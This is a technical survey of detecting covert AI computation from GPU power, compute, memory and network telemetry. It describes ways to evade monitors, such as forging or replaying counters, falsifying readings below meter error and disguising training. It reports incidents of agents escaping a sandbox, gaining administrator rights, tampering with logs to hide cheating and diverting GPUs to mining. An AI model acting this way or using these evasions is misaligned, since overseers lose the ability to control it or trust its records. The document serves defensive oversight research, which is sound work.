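# Detecting hidden AI computation from power, compute, memory and network measurements

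## What is being watched, who is watching, and what could be hidden

Large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once, and a data centre may hold thousands of them. Anyone responsible for these machines can check their work in two ways. A content check examines inputs and outputs, such as prompts, answers, program code, written reasoning and logs. Telemetry measures how hard the hardware works without reading the content. It records power draw, how busy the processors are, how much memory is in use and how much traffic the hardware sends over the network.

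Where a content check is possible, it is often the better tool because it gives direct evidence of what the work is for. But a government may refuse to show its models and data to a rival's inspectors, and content checks inside a single company have gaps too. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act by running programs and using tools) escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs to hide their cheating from the test's scorer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, attribute such incidents to weaknesses in developers' internal monitoring and containment.

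Covert computation is work run on a machine without the knowledge or approval of the party responsible for overseeing the machine. How well can someone detect such work from measurements of power, compute, memory and network traffic, without reading its content? How much does this depend on who controls the hardware and the measurements?

### What could be hidden

The simplest case is an unauthorised workload, such as an undeclared training run or cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident in which an agent diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining. Such workloads need a lot of arithmetic, so they should increase power draw, processor utilisation and memory use, or slow down the permitted work on the same machine. Whether the monitor (the party watching the measurements) notices depends on how well it knows how much power the machine should be drawing.

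Hidden reasoning is computation that affects a model's answer but leaves no readable trace in its text. Some forms require extra computation. A model might emit filler tokens, which carry no apparent meaning, or pass its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a word. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) reports that in "looped" models, which are the second type, computation per token rises with the number of loops while the parameter count stays fixed. Extra steps should therefore lengthen the response time and raise the number of operations per answer. Other hidden reasoning may take place within the arithmetic that the model performs for every token anyway, which would add no computation for a meter to detect.

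Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system, involves little arithmetic but should increase outbound network traffic. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, all of which has to leave by some route, though the machine's power draw may barely change. A stolen password fits in a few bytes, so measuring traffic volume would not reveal its theft.

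### What the work costs

AI computation is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as one multiplication or addition. A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of a few characters each. It processes each token in a forward pass, which sends the token, converted to a list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Each weight used takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Active parameters are the weights used for a given token, and models known as mixtures of experts use only some of their weights for each one. A model with 70 billion active parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer.

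Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), together with a correction for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × model width

In a transformer of standard shape, the correction as a fraction of 2N equals the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. A model with a width of 8,192 needs about 8% more compute than 2N at a context of 8,192 tokens, but at roughly 98,000 tokens the correction is as large as 2N. A monitor who applied the 2N rule without this correction to an agent with a very long transcript could therefore mistake ordinary attention for hidden work.

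Training consists of repeated steps, each with a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update. The forward pass yields a prediction. The backward pass works out the gradients, that is, how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the optimiser update then adjusts the weights. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass because each layer has two products to compute where it previously had one. Write a layer as y = Wx, with x the input and W the weights. Let g be the gradient of the error with respect to y. The layer has to compute:

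- gxᵀ, the gradient for its own weights
- Wᵀg, the gradient that the layer below needs in order to continue

Each of the two products in the backward pass takes about as many operations as the forward pass, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations and the two passes together take 6N, or 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per training token for the 70-billion-parameter model.

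The optimiser update adds little arithmetic but has to access every trained weight in memory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current that a single GPU drew and found that this brief, lower-current phase helped most in distinguishing training from inference.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. Frozen weights need no gradients of their own, so the first of the two products is not needed for them and the total falls towards 4N. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same saving to a frozen network. LoRA therefore uses less compute than full training and has a physical profile closer to that of inference, which is partly why it recurs among the hard cases for detectors.

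Inference, running a trained model to produce output, needs only forward passes. It has two phases. Prefill processes many of the prompt's tokens together, and decode then generates the answer one token at a time. Both take about 2N operations per token, but they load the chip differently. During prefill, the chip reads the weights from memory once for many tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode, it must read the weights again for each new token, so memory tends to limit the speed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models prefill as short bursts that draw more power than decode. It models decode as having no regular cycle, because serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step. Training across many GPUs does have a regular cycle, in which the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second.

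US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 6N operations per token, a 70-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Such a threshold applies to total operations, so a monitor has to add up work over months and perhaps across several sites.

Converting a FLOP count into an expected power reading is difficult. The 2N and 6N rules give the number of operations the algorithm requires, but the chip may execute more, and the energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) counts the operations the chip executes, because those are the ones that use energy.

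### Who is watching whom

The operator is the party that runs the hardware and its software. It is sometimes also the monitor, and sometimes the party with something to hide. Telemetry can come from counters on the chip, such as those that NVIDIA GPUs report through the company's management library, NVML, or from a separate meter on the power cable. Who controls the counters and the meter varies a good deal across the settings where people have proposed using them.

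| Situation | Monitor | Control of the software | Control of the on-chip counters | Control of an external meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent inside its developer's cluster | Developer | Developer; the agent controls programs in its sandbox | Developer, unless the agent gains administrator rights | Developer |
| Customer renting cloud GPUs | Cloud provider | Customer for its own programs, provider for the system beneath them | Provider | Provider |
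| Operator facing an outside inspector | Inspector | Operator | Operator, unless tamper-resistant hardware protects them | Inspector |

In theory the developer is in the strongest position, because it owns all the equipment and can meter any cable. But an agent can extend its control. In the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI, agents that started in isolated containers gained administrator rights over a cluster that hosted them, and staff found them through alerts from cybersecurity tools. An agent with such rights could in principle falsify whatever the affected machines report about themselves, and could also start its own jobs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that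 the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) named spikes in GPU use and unauthorised provisioning of hardware as the most visible signs that an agent is hosting itself, though this is one expert's opinion and not a measurement.

A cloud customer has fewer ways to hide computation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) assumes that the customer controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the layer that divides machines among customers, or the hardware. Under this assumption, the provider's readings are reliable. Detection is still difficult because the provider's many customers run all sorts of legitimate work, and because a customer can split a training run among several providers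 so that none of them hosts a reportable amount.

The outside inspector faces the opponent with the most control, the operator. In their study of power limits, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, while the inspector has only a trusted meter. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could also forge the on-chip counters, or replay old readings from authorised work while something else runs. The operator in this setting usually declares the jobs its machines are running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore divide the inspector's task into checking that the declared work follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared work, whether in known data centres or in secret ones. A meter can help only at the known sites.

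In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assumed that the likely violators would be well-resourced states. They thought that classifying a chip's activity from measurements such as power consumption was "likely difficult", though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Most of the experiments of 2026 address the inspector's problem of classifying activity from such measurements.

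Their results do not carry over automatically to the other settings. For example, a detector might separate training from inference using counters that have not been tampered with. A cloud provider could adopt it largely unchanged, but an inspector could not rely on it until someone had secured the counters. A frontier developer needs to know whether a job has approval, which the detector cannot show because much of the permitted work in the developer's cluster is training.

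Baker and colleagues also consider computation on a larger scale, with thousands of chips working for months. An agent's private job might use only a few GPUs for an afternoon and be indistinguishable from normal fluctuations in a building's power supply.

Rahman and Tajdari, however, expect evasion strategies to transfer reasonably well between cloud customers and hardware operators, since neither can train a model without running the backward pass, which makes training about three times as energy-intensive as inference on the same number of tokens. This seems right for training, but a power meter does not count tokens, and a little training can use the same total energy as a lot of inference, so a detector also has to measure how the load varies over time. The argument does not apply to exfiltration or hidden reasoning, because neither needs a backward pass.

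It is less clear what to expect from an AI agent. Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, devised the disguises in their GPU experiments themselves, taking the role of a human customer or operator. An agent would probably have less control over clocks and scheduling than a data-centre owner has, but it might try many more variants of a disguise than a research team has time for.

### How to read a detector's score

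A detector's detection rate is the share of cases of covert work that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor cuts a recording into 1,000 short windows, of which 20 contain covert training and 980 contain only permitted work. The detector flags 18 of the 20 and 49 of the 980. Its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, but 49 of its 67 alarms are false. At the same two rates, the share of alarms that are false would be even higher if covert work were rarer.

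The number of false alarms also depends on the length of the window being classified. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, on 30-second windows without deliberate disguise, detected 98.9% of training at a false-alarm rate of about 3%. A day contains 2,880 such windows if they do not overlap, so a GPU doing only permitted work would set off nearly 90 false alarms daily if the errors were evenly spread. In practice, the errors would probably cluster in a few workloads that are hard to classify. Kimpson, Baker and Graham fix their false-alarm rate for facility power at 1% per five-minute window, which would still mean about three false alarms a day. One remedy is to wait for repeated flags. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong, and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

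Detection rates depend heavily on what was in the detector's training data. The rate for disguise strategies left out of training is a better guide to how a detector would fare against an inventive opponent than the rate for familiar ones. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest round, in which the evader could inspect the detector's internals, the retrained detector caught every run that used a strategy from its training data, but only 43–87% of runs that used a new one. An unfamiliar AI model is a milder test than an unfamiliar strategy. For a diluted form of LoRA, Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate was 86–100% when the model was new and 48–88% when the strategy was new. Even the lower rates are for disguises the researchers thought of, and an operator with more at stake may think of others.

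## Choosing the measurements and deciding how far to trust them

A monitor can take measurements at several points between the chip and the building's power supply. Readings from the chip give the most detail about the computation, but they usually reach the monitor through software that the operator controls. Meters further from the chip are harder to falsify, but they combine the power of many components into one figure. The rates below for meters and logs are typical and vary with the product and its settings.

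| Measurement | What it records | Rate | Cost to the running job | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML counters | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the GPU is, traffic between GPU and server | Usually polled about once a second | Negligible | Anyone with administrator rights on the server |
| Performance counters, read with a profiler | Memory accesses, instructions and other low-level events | Once per program that runs on the GPU | Very high for detailed profiling | Anyone with administrator rights on the server |
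| Current probe on a GPU's supply cable | Current flowing to one GPU | Thousands of times a second | None | Someone with physical access to the cable or probe |
| Server or rack meter | Total power, including processors and fans | Every second to every minute | None | Someone with physical access, or with control of the meter's software |
| Facility meter | Power for the whole site, including cooling | Many times a second to every few minutes | None | Someone who can bypass the meter or alter its data link |
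| Network flow records | Addresses, times and number of bytes for each connection | Once per connection, or every few minutes for long ones | None | Whoever administers the network equipment |
| Job-scheduler accounts | Who requested which GPUs, when and for how long | Once per job | None | The scheduler's administrator; work started outside the scheduler leaves no entry |

### Readings from the chip

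NVML counters are the easiest to collect. Rahman and Tajdari polled nine of them once a second without measurably slowing the monitored job. The power counter is the most useful of the nine for estimating computation, but it has gaps.

A high-end NVIDIA GPU measures its power by sending the supply current through a small resistor and reading the voltage across it. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) examined how more than 70 GPUs process that signal. They ran a program that alternated between heavy arithmetic and sleep, and compared the reported power with an external meter taking 5,000 samples a second for the cards they had on hand. The A100 updated its reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averaged only the latest 25 milliseconds, so the readings left out 75% of the running time. Readings from older Pascal and Volta cards left out half. On the H100,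 the reading NVIDIA labels "instant" also averages 25 milliseconds, while the default reading averages a full second.

The effect can be large for short or regularly repeating work. On an A100, readings for one program that ran for about a third of a second ranged from 80 to 200 watts. When the load repeated every 100 milliseconds, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Yang and colleagues cut this to under 5% by inserting short delays that shifted the work relative to the sampling window. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's on-board readings refresh about 10 times per second, and that other researchers lengthen their test programs by several orders of magnitude to get enough samples.

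A monitor cannot rearrange the jobs it is watching, so it has to rely on long recordings. If it polls an A100 once a second, each reading covers a 25-millisecond window, so the readings cover 2.5% of the running time. That is probably enough to estimate the average power of a job that lasts for hours, but it would usually miss a burst of a few dozen milliseconds.

The reported power values can also be wrong by more than the 5 watts stated in NVIDIA's documentation. Yang and colleagues found errors of roughly 5% either way, which is 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU. The error varied from card to card, with no pattern by model or manufacturer. On any one card, though, reported power rose almost perfectly linearly with true power, so a monitor can compare a GPU with its own past more safely than with other GPUs. The 5% is approximate because the external meter had a rated error of its own (half an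 ampere, or 4% at 12.5 amperes). However, a fault in the meter would probably have shifted all the cards' results the same way, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between cards.

Kimpson and colleagues note that in October 2026 NVIDIA's NVML reference still gave an accuracy figure only for the power readings of two old GPU generations, Fermi and Kepler, and none for the A100's energy counter. A monitor that needs an error margin therefore has to calibrate against an external meter.

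Newer GPUs measure activity better than older ones. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes NVML metrics, available since the Hopper generation, that the GPU accumulates continuously. A monitor can read them at most ten times a second, but spikes in load between readings are still counted. The metrics measure how busy parts of the chip were, so they do not fill the gaps in power sampling.

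### Profilers

Hardware performance counters give much more detail. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, reads them for each kernel, a single program that the GPU runs, such as one matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* lists measurements of bottlenecks in the memory system, traffic on the links between GPUs, and occupancy, which is the share of the chip's capacity for parallel threads that a kernel uses. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* page explains that reading the counters requires administrator rights unless an administrator opens them to other users.

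*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used this profiler to check the size of a language model without reading its weights. A customer paying a cloud company for a large model might want such a check in case the company runs a smaller one. The tests in the paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, compare the counters with claimed sizes 25% above and below the true one. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours.

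This rules out continuous profiling of working machines. A spot check is more practical, because Wave's size test needs a model to generate only two tokens. But an operator would notice such a slowdown and know that a check was under way, so good behaviour during the check would be weak evidence of good behaviour during the rest of the day. *ShadowScope* (2025) covers a related use of counters, in which a monitor compares a kernel's behaviour with a trusted recording of the same kernel. This method suits cases where the expected programs are already known.

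### Meters outside the chip

A current probe on the supply cable does not depend on NVIDIA's sampling or the operator's software. One type clamps onto the cable and senses the magnetic field around it. This type needs no rewiring, but Yang and colleagues describe it as less accurate. The other type is a resistor in the path of the current, like the sensor on the GPU itself, and installing it requires disconnecting the card.

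A probe on the cable can still miss some of the power, because a GPU that plugs into an expansion slot can draw up to 75 watts through the slot. Yang and colleagues added a connector to capture most of that power. The software that reads a meter can also limit how much detail it provides. Their meter sampled internally 34,000 times a second, but the supplied software delivered only 10 readings a second, while the researchers' own software reached 5,000.

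Server meters are cheaper but coarser. Rahman and Tajdari checked their NVML power readings on a desktop computer against a household smart plug, matching the two sets of timestamps to within half a second. The plug measured the whole computer, so a busy processor or a faster fan would also have raised its reading. Rack and facility meters combine more machines, so a single GPU's power use is harder to pick out of the total.

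Network and scheduler records provide information that power measurements cannot. A flow record shows how many bytes went to which address, but not their content. Of the entries in the table, only a scheduler account links work to the person or program that submitted it.

### Why an operator can forge software readings

A power reading passes through several layers before it reaches a monitor. Firmware, the software built into the GPU, processes the sensor's signal. The driver collects the result, NVML passes it to a monitoring program, and that program sends it over the network. Someone with administrator rights on the server controls every layer after the firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that an administrator can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use.

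No classifier can make up for forged or replayed readings, so Rahman and Tajdari make their results for hardware operators conditional on three protections:

- A protected read path. The monitoring program has to take its values from a part of the chip, or from verified firmware, that the operator cannot alter.
- A signed channel. A key held in the hardware signs the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way. Each batch also has to include a fresh random number from the monitor, which exposes a replay of old readings.
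- Attested monitoring software. The hardware has to prove to the monitor that the approved program is running, with the approved classifier inside it. Otherwise the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

All three protect the reading only after the sensor has produced it. Yang and colleagues mention that overclocking enthusiasts already tamper with the sensing resistor to push a card past its power limit. A reading from an altered sensor would be wrong even if its signature were valid, so an inspector would also need seals on the circuit board or an external meter for comparison.

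### What confidential computing changes

NVIDIA already sells some of these parts. Its confidential-computing mode, introduced with the H100, protects a customer's code and data from the server's owner. According to NVIDIA, each H100 has a unique private key burned into it and produces a signed report on its firmware and configuration. The customer can check this report before sending any data. A valid report shows that the GPU is genuine and correctly set up, but it doesn't record what work the GPU has done.

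The mode also limits what a monitor can measure. When it is fully on, NVIDIA disables the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is computing. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the Hopper and Blackwell generations, the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, receives only anonymous information about the card's health. A development mode turns the counters back on but weakens security, and the signed report shows that someone has selected it.

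*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports the same restrictions in practice. Kernel profiling was disabled automatically, and timers on the GPU sometimes returned negative durations. Utilisation and power were still readable, but a GPU that earlier jobs had left in an unclear state could show 100% utilisation and raised power while doing less work, until someone rebooted it. A monitor could easily mistake that for a hidden job. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* state that profiling tools also do not work in the mode that gives one customer a whole server of Hopper GPUs.

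The basic counters seem to remain available in confidential computing mode, but the customer controls access to them, because only the driver inside the customer's virtual machine communicates with the GPU. A cloud provider that wanted NVML readings would have to get them from the customer it was monitoring, or rely on meters outside the server. Confidential computing was built to keep the provider out, so a monitoring scheme would have to add its own protected channel for sending telemetry out.

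It is also unclear how well the protection would hold against a state or a large company. NVIDIA says the mode is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and an operator with its own data centre has the access and time to carry them out. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found the design hard to evaluate because much of it is closed. Monfared and colleagues point to practical, low-cost breaks that other researchers have demonstrated.

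### Timing the GPU with puzzles

Monfared and colleagues propose a method that needs no trusted counters. A challenger sends the GPU a computation with a fresh random input and times the answer. If another job is using the same parts of the chip, the answer comes late. The random input stops the operator from preparing answers in advance. In the continuous version, the challenger averages the time per round, T̄, and accepts the GPU's behaviour if

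T̄ ≤ 1/λ_min

where λ_min is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. With λ_min at 0.5, an average above two seconds would count as a deviation.

They built four probes, each of which loads the GPU differently. The proof-of-work probe resembles cryptocurrency mining. The GPU feeds candidate inputs to a hash function, which scrambles data into a fixed-length number, until one result falls below a target. The hash function needs a lot of memory, so the probe loads the memory as well as the processor. The number of attempts is random, and the solving times follow an exponential distribution. The relative error of an average over n rounds is therefore 1/√n, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 rounds.

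On a T4, a small data-centre GPU, the researchers ran this probe alone and then beside each of two language models generating text. A model with 1.1 billion parameters, using about 2 gigabytes of memory, delayed the probe's answers moderately, and one with 7 billion parameters, using about 9 gigabytes, delayed them more.

The delay-function probe requires a long chain of squarings in which each step depends on the previous result, so extra processors cannot finish a chain sooner, although a GPU can compute hundreds of chains in parallel. Solving times vary far less than for proof of work, so a challenger needs fewer rounds. The probe runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores and slows down when a language model also uses them. The size of the slowdown depends on the model's software, because some models run mostly on other units.

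Those other units are the tensor cores, which do the matrix multiplications that make up most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The matrix probe uses them directly, multiplying square matrices with 32,768 rows. To check a product C of two matrices A and B, the challenger can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication. A wrong product passes one such check with probability at most 1/2, so it would pass all five checks in the experiment with probability at most 1/32. On an H100, larger language models delayed this probe more than smaller ones did. This is the most relevant timing probe for AI work, since a job that avoided the tensor cores would be very slow.

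In the memory probe, the challenger stores a large block of random data in the GPU's own memory and, at random moments, asks for a hash that requires scattered reads across the block. If another job has pushed the block out to the server's main memory, the reads cross a slower connection and the answer takes longer. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds over 550 tests, and the cases were easy to tell apart. A 72-billion-parameter model forced part of the block out and produced the delay, while answers came back faster with smaller models. An H100 of this type has 80 gigabytes, so a job that fits in the remaining 20 could presumably go undetected by this probe.

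The probes also differ in how much they interfere with ordinary work. Monfared and colleagues ran each probe for ten minutes alongside working language models. The three continuous probes noticeably raised power draw, took up memory and reduced the number of tokens the models produced per second. The memory probe ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes and had a negligible effect on power and speed. But while its block is in place, most of that memory is unavailable for ordinary work.

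These results show that the signals exist, but the study sets no thresholds and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so we don't yet know how reliable a detector built on them would be. The competing jobs were language models producing text, so the effect of a training run is untested. A late answer shows only that the GPU is busy, and an approved job would delay it too. The method therefore seems best suited to GPUs that the operator has declared idle or lightly used.

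Another machine could also answer for the busy GPU. To make this harder, the researchers derive a fingerprint from small rounding differences characteristic of each GPU model. They accept that the fingerprint cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model, but an inspector in a hall with thousands of identical chips might not be able to accept that limit.

### Instruments for a developer watching its own agents

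A developer mainly needs to know whether a job has approval, so it makes sense to start with scheduler accounts. The developer can poll NVML once a second on every GPU, with almost no overhead, and look for GPUs that are working with no scheduled job. On Hopper and later cards, metrics that accumulate continuously would also catch short bursts. To detect the copying of weights, the developer can use flow records from the edge of the cluster.

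Because an agent with administrator rights could falsify these records, the developer should copy the readings to a separate system as they arrive and compare them with a meter that no agent can reach. Even a rough comparison can reveal a large falsification. In a server with eight 700-watt GPUs, each reading could be off by 5%, or 35 watts. The error in the total is about 35 × √8, or roughly 100 watts, if the errors are independent, and 280 watts if they are all in the same direction. If a GPU ran at full load while its records showed it idle, the meter and the records would differ by several hundred watts. That difference should be noticeable once the developer has allowed for processors and fans, but a falsification of 50 watts would be too small to detect this way.

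Profilers are worth running only on a machine already under suspicion. The timed puzzles add little here because the developer can install meters anywhere.

### Instruments for an outside inspector

An inspector begins with its own sealed meter for the whole site and its own probes on supply cables to show what individual GPUs are doing. In an operating data centre, clamp-on probes would be easier to install than resistors but less accurate. If the agreement covers only very large training runs, probes on a random sample of GPUs may be enough. To find a job running on only a few GPUs, the inspector would need a probe on nearly every GPU.

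*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring data leaving the site with taps on every cable connecting the cluster to the outside world. The taps compute hashes of all the traffic, which commit the operator to what it sent without revealing it. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash and have a protected facility check it. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which matters between rival states. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for the same setting that could be installed in existing data centres, though he presents it as a draft for others to correct.

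An inspector could use timed puzzles for surprise checks on GPUs that the operator has declared idle, but someone would first need to measure the puzzles' error rates. NVML counters would come last. Until hardware protects their readings from the moment they are measured until they are signed, an inspector can treat them as part of the operator's declaration and use the probes to look for contradictions.

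## What malware detection from hardware signals has shown

Security researchers used hardware measurements to look for malware years before anyone tried to find covert AI training that way. Their early results were encouraging, but later work showed that several of the tests had been too easy. AI monitoring uses the same method of recording machines doing permitted and forbidden work, training a classifier on the recordings, and testing whether it can sort new ones.

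In most of these studies, a machine's owner is looking for software that an intruder installed. The owner controls the meter, as an AI developer would, but has no reason to falsify the readings, so the evidence does not cover an operator who falsifies them. Nearly all of the evidence also comes from ordinary processors (CPUs), not GPUs.

### The first detectors

CPUs also have performance counters, which count events such as cache misses (failed attempts to find data in the chip's fast local memory). *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* (Demme, Maycock and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these counts could identify malware. Antivirus scanners look for known strings of instructions, so a malware author can evade them by rewriting the code, but it is harder to change what the program does. A program that secretly logs someone's location has to start the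 GPS receiver, wait for a signal and store the data, however its code is written. Demme and colleagues expected each of these phases to leave a similar pattern in the counters across versions of the program.

The researchers collected 503 malicious and 210 harmless programs, mostly for Android phones, and read six counters every 25,000 processor cycles. They trained classifiers on a third of the variants in each malware family and tested them on the rest, using different harmless programs for training and testing. The classifier labelled threads, the separate strands of work within a program. At a false-alarm rate of 10% or less, it flagged 96.6% of the threads from AnserverBot, a family with 187 variants that supplied 83% of the malicious threads in the test. It flagged about 77% of the threads from the other families combined.

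Seven malware families had a detection rate of 100%, but six of them had only one program each. For those six, Demme and colleagues trained and tested on separate runs of the same program, and the test runs contained only 32 threads in total. The results on harmless software depended heavily on one Android system program, which made up most of the harmless test data and which the classifiers recognised very well. Performance fell when the researchers removed it. Classifying shorter stretches of activity produced many more false alarms.

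Some of the errors may have come from the labels. Demme and colleagues labelled every thread of a malicious app as malicious, although such apps often contain a lot of harmless code. Detection was weaker for rootkits, which hide an intruder's activity by altering how other programs run. A rootkit changes the host program's counts only slightly.

Clark, Ransford and colleagues measured power instead, building *WattsUpDoc* (2013) to detect malware on medical devices, whose manufacturers often forbid hospitals to install antivirus software. They put a small resistor in a wall outlet, sampled the voltage across it 250,000 times a second and cut the recording into five-second pieces. For each piece they calculated eight statistics, such as the mean and variance, and the strength of the signal in ten frequency bands. They tested the method on a machine that mixes intravenous nutrition and on an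 industrial computer for electrical substations.

With malware from the training data, the classifier labelled more than 94% of the pieces correctly on the mixing machine and more than 98% on the substation computer. With new malware, the figures fell to 84.2% and 91.3%. For comparison, Clark and colleagues report a detection rate of 55% for a commercial antivirus product. In 2015, WeLiveSecurity reported that two large US hospitals were about to try the system.

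Both machines do a few repetitive jobs, so unusual activity stands out. Clark and colleagues assumed it would be impractical to work out the full state of a general-purpose computer from its power draw, and they excluded malware designed to evade power analysis. The mixing machine is fairly similar to a server that runs one AI model all day, but not to a research cluster where hundreds of people run different experiments.

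### Cryptomining

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to detect than malware in general, because a miner runs one algorithm over and over and earns money only while it runs. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) compared the mining of 11 cryptocurrencies with 11 demanding everyday tasks, including video encoding, a Skype call and a computer game. The researchers used two laptops and made 50 recordings of each program, each lasting 30 seconds and tracking 28 kinds of hardware event ten times a second. The classifier was nearly perfect, even with only five seconds of data.

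Gangwal and colleagues considered miners that try to evade detection by mining more slowly or by running other calculations at the same time to obscure the pattern. Both methods reduce the miner's income, and the researchers assumed that an attacker would not accept the loss. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) still lists both evasions as drawbacks of detection from performance measurements, along with the need for administrator rights. It notes that some detectors add network measurements to compensate.

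Covert training is also repetitive, and a disguise that halves its speed doubles the time or the number of chips it needs. But the assumption about profit is weaker for covert training, because a state that wants a forbidden model might accept a long delay, and an AI agent using its developer's GPUs does not pay for the wasted computation.

### How the choice of test data inflates accuracy

The way researchers divide their recordings between training and testing can make a detector look better than it is. Gangwal and colleagues had 1,100 recordings of 22 programs and set aside a random tenth for testing, so the training data included about 45 recordings of each program. A classifier can do well on such a test by learning to recognise those 22 programs, without learning what mining programs have in common or how they differ from other programs. It might do much worse on a laptop running a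 program that wasn't in the training data.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used miner programs that were absent from training, and they expected the method to adapt to new currencies. The everyday tasks are the weaker part of the design, because a real laptop runs far more than 11 kinds of program. A tenth of the data includes only 55 recordings of everyday work, so even if the classifier made no mistakes on those, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

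In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) measured how the split between training and test data affects results. They ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless Windows programs 32 times each, for a minute per run, and restored the machines to a clean state after each malware run. They trained six common types of classifier using two kinds of split. The first divided the recordings at random, so a program could appear in both training and testing. The second put all 32 recordings of a program in either the training set or the test set. They repeated the training and testing 1,000 times with different random divisions.

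The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). A perfect detector scores 100.

| Classifier | One split, by recording | One split, by program | Average of 1,000 repeats, by recording | Average of 1,000 repeats, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| Decision tree | 83.4 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
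| Nearest neighbours | 83.6 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| Neural network | 78.8 | 35.7 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| AdaBoost | 75.0 | 70.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 14.3 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

In the single split, every classifier did worse on new programs, and the neural network's detection rate dropped from 75% to 22%. But the averages over repeated splits hardly differ. The results consistently varied more when Zhou and colleagues split the data by program than when they split it by recording. For the random forest, three standard deviations came to 2.3 points by program and 1.3 points by recording. The neural network's drop therefore seems to have been mostly bad luck with one split, which is a good reason to distrust any study that reports only one.

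In this dataset, splitting by recording inflated accuracy less than the critique suggests. One likely reason is that the 962 malicious programs belonged to only 35 families, so a program held back for testing usually had close relatives in the training data. Holding back whole families would have been a harder test and would have better shown how the detector handles new kinds of malware.

The stronger evidence against these detectors is that even the best scored only about 84. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a detector of this quality would wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 program files in a standard Windows 7 installation. Their estimate is too high because it applies the share of alarms that are false (20%) to all harmless files. The random forest's results on new programs give a false-alarm rate of about 15%, or about 190 files, which would still make the detector unusable.

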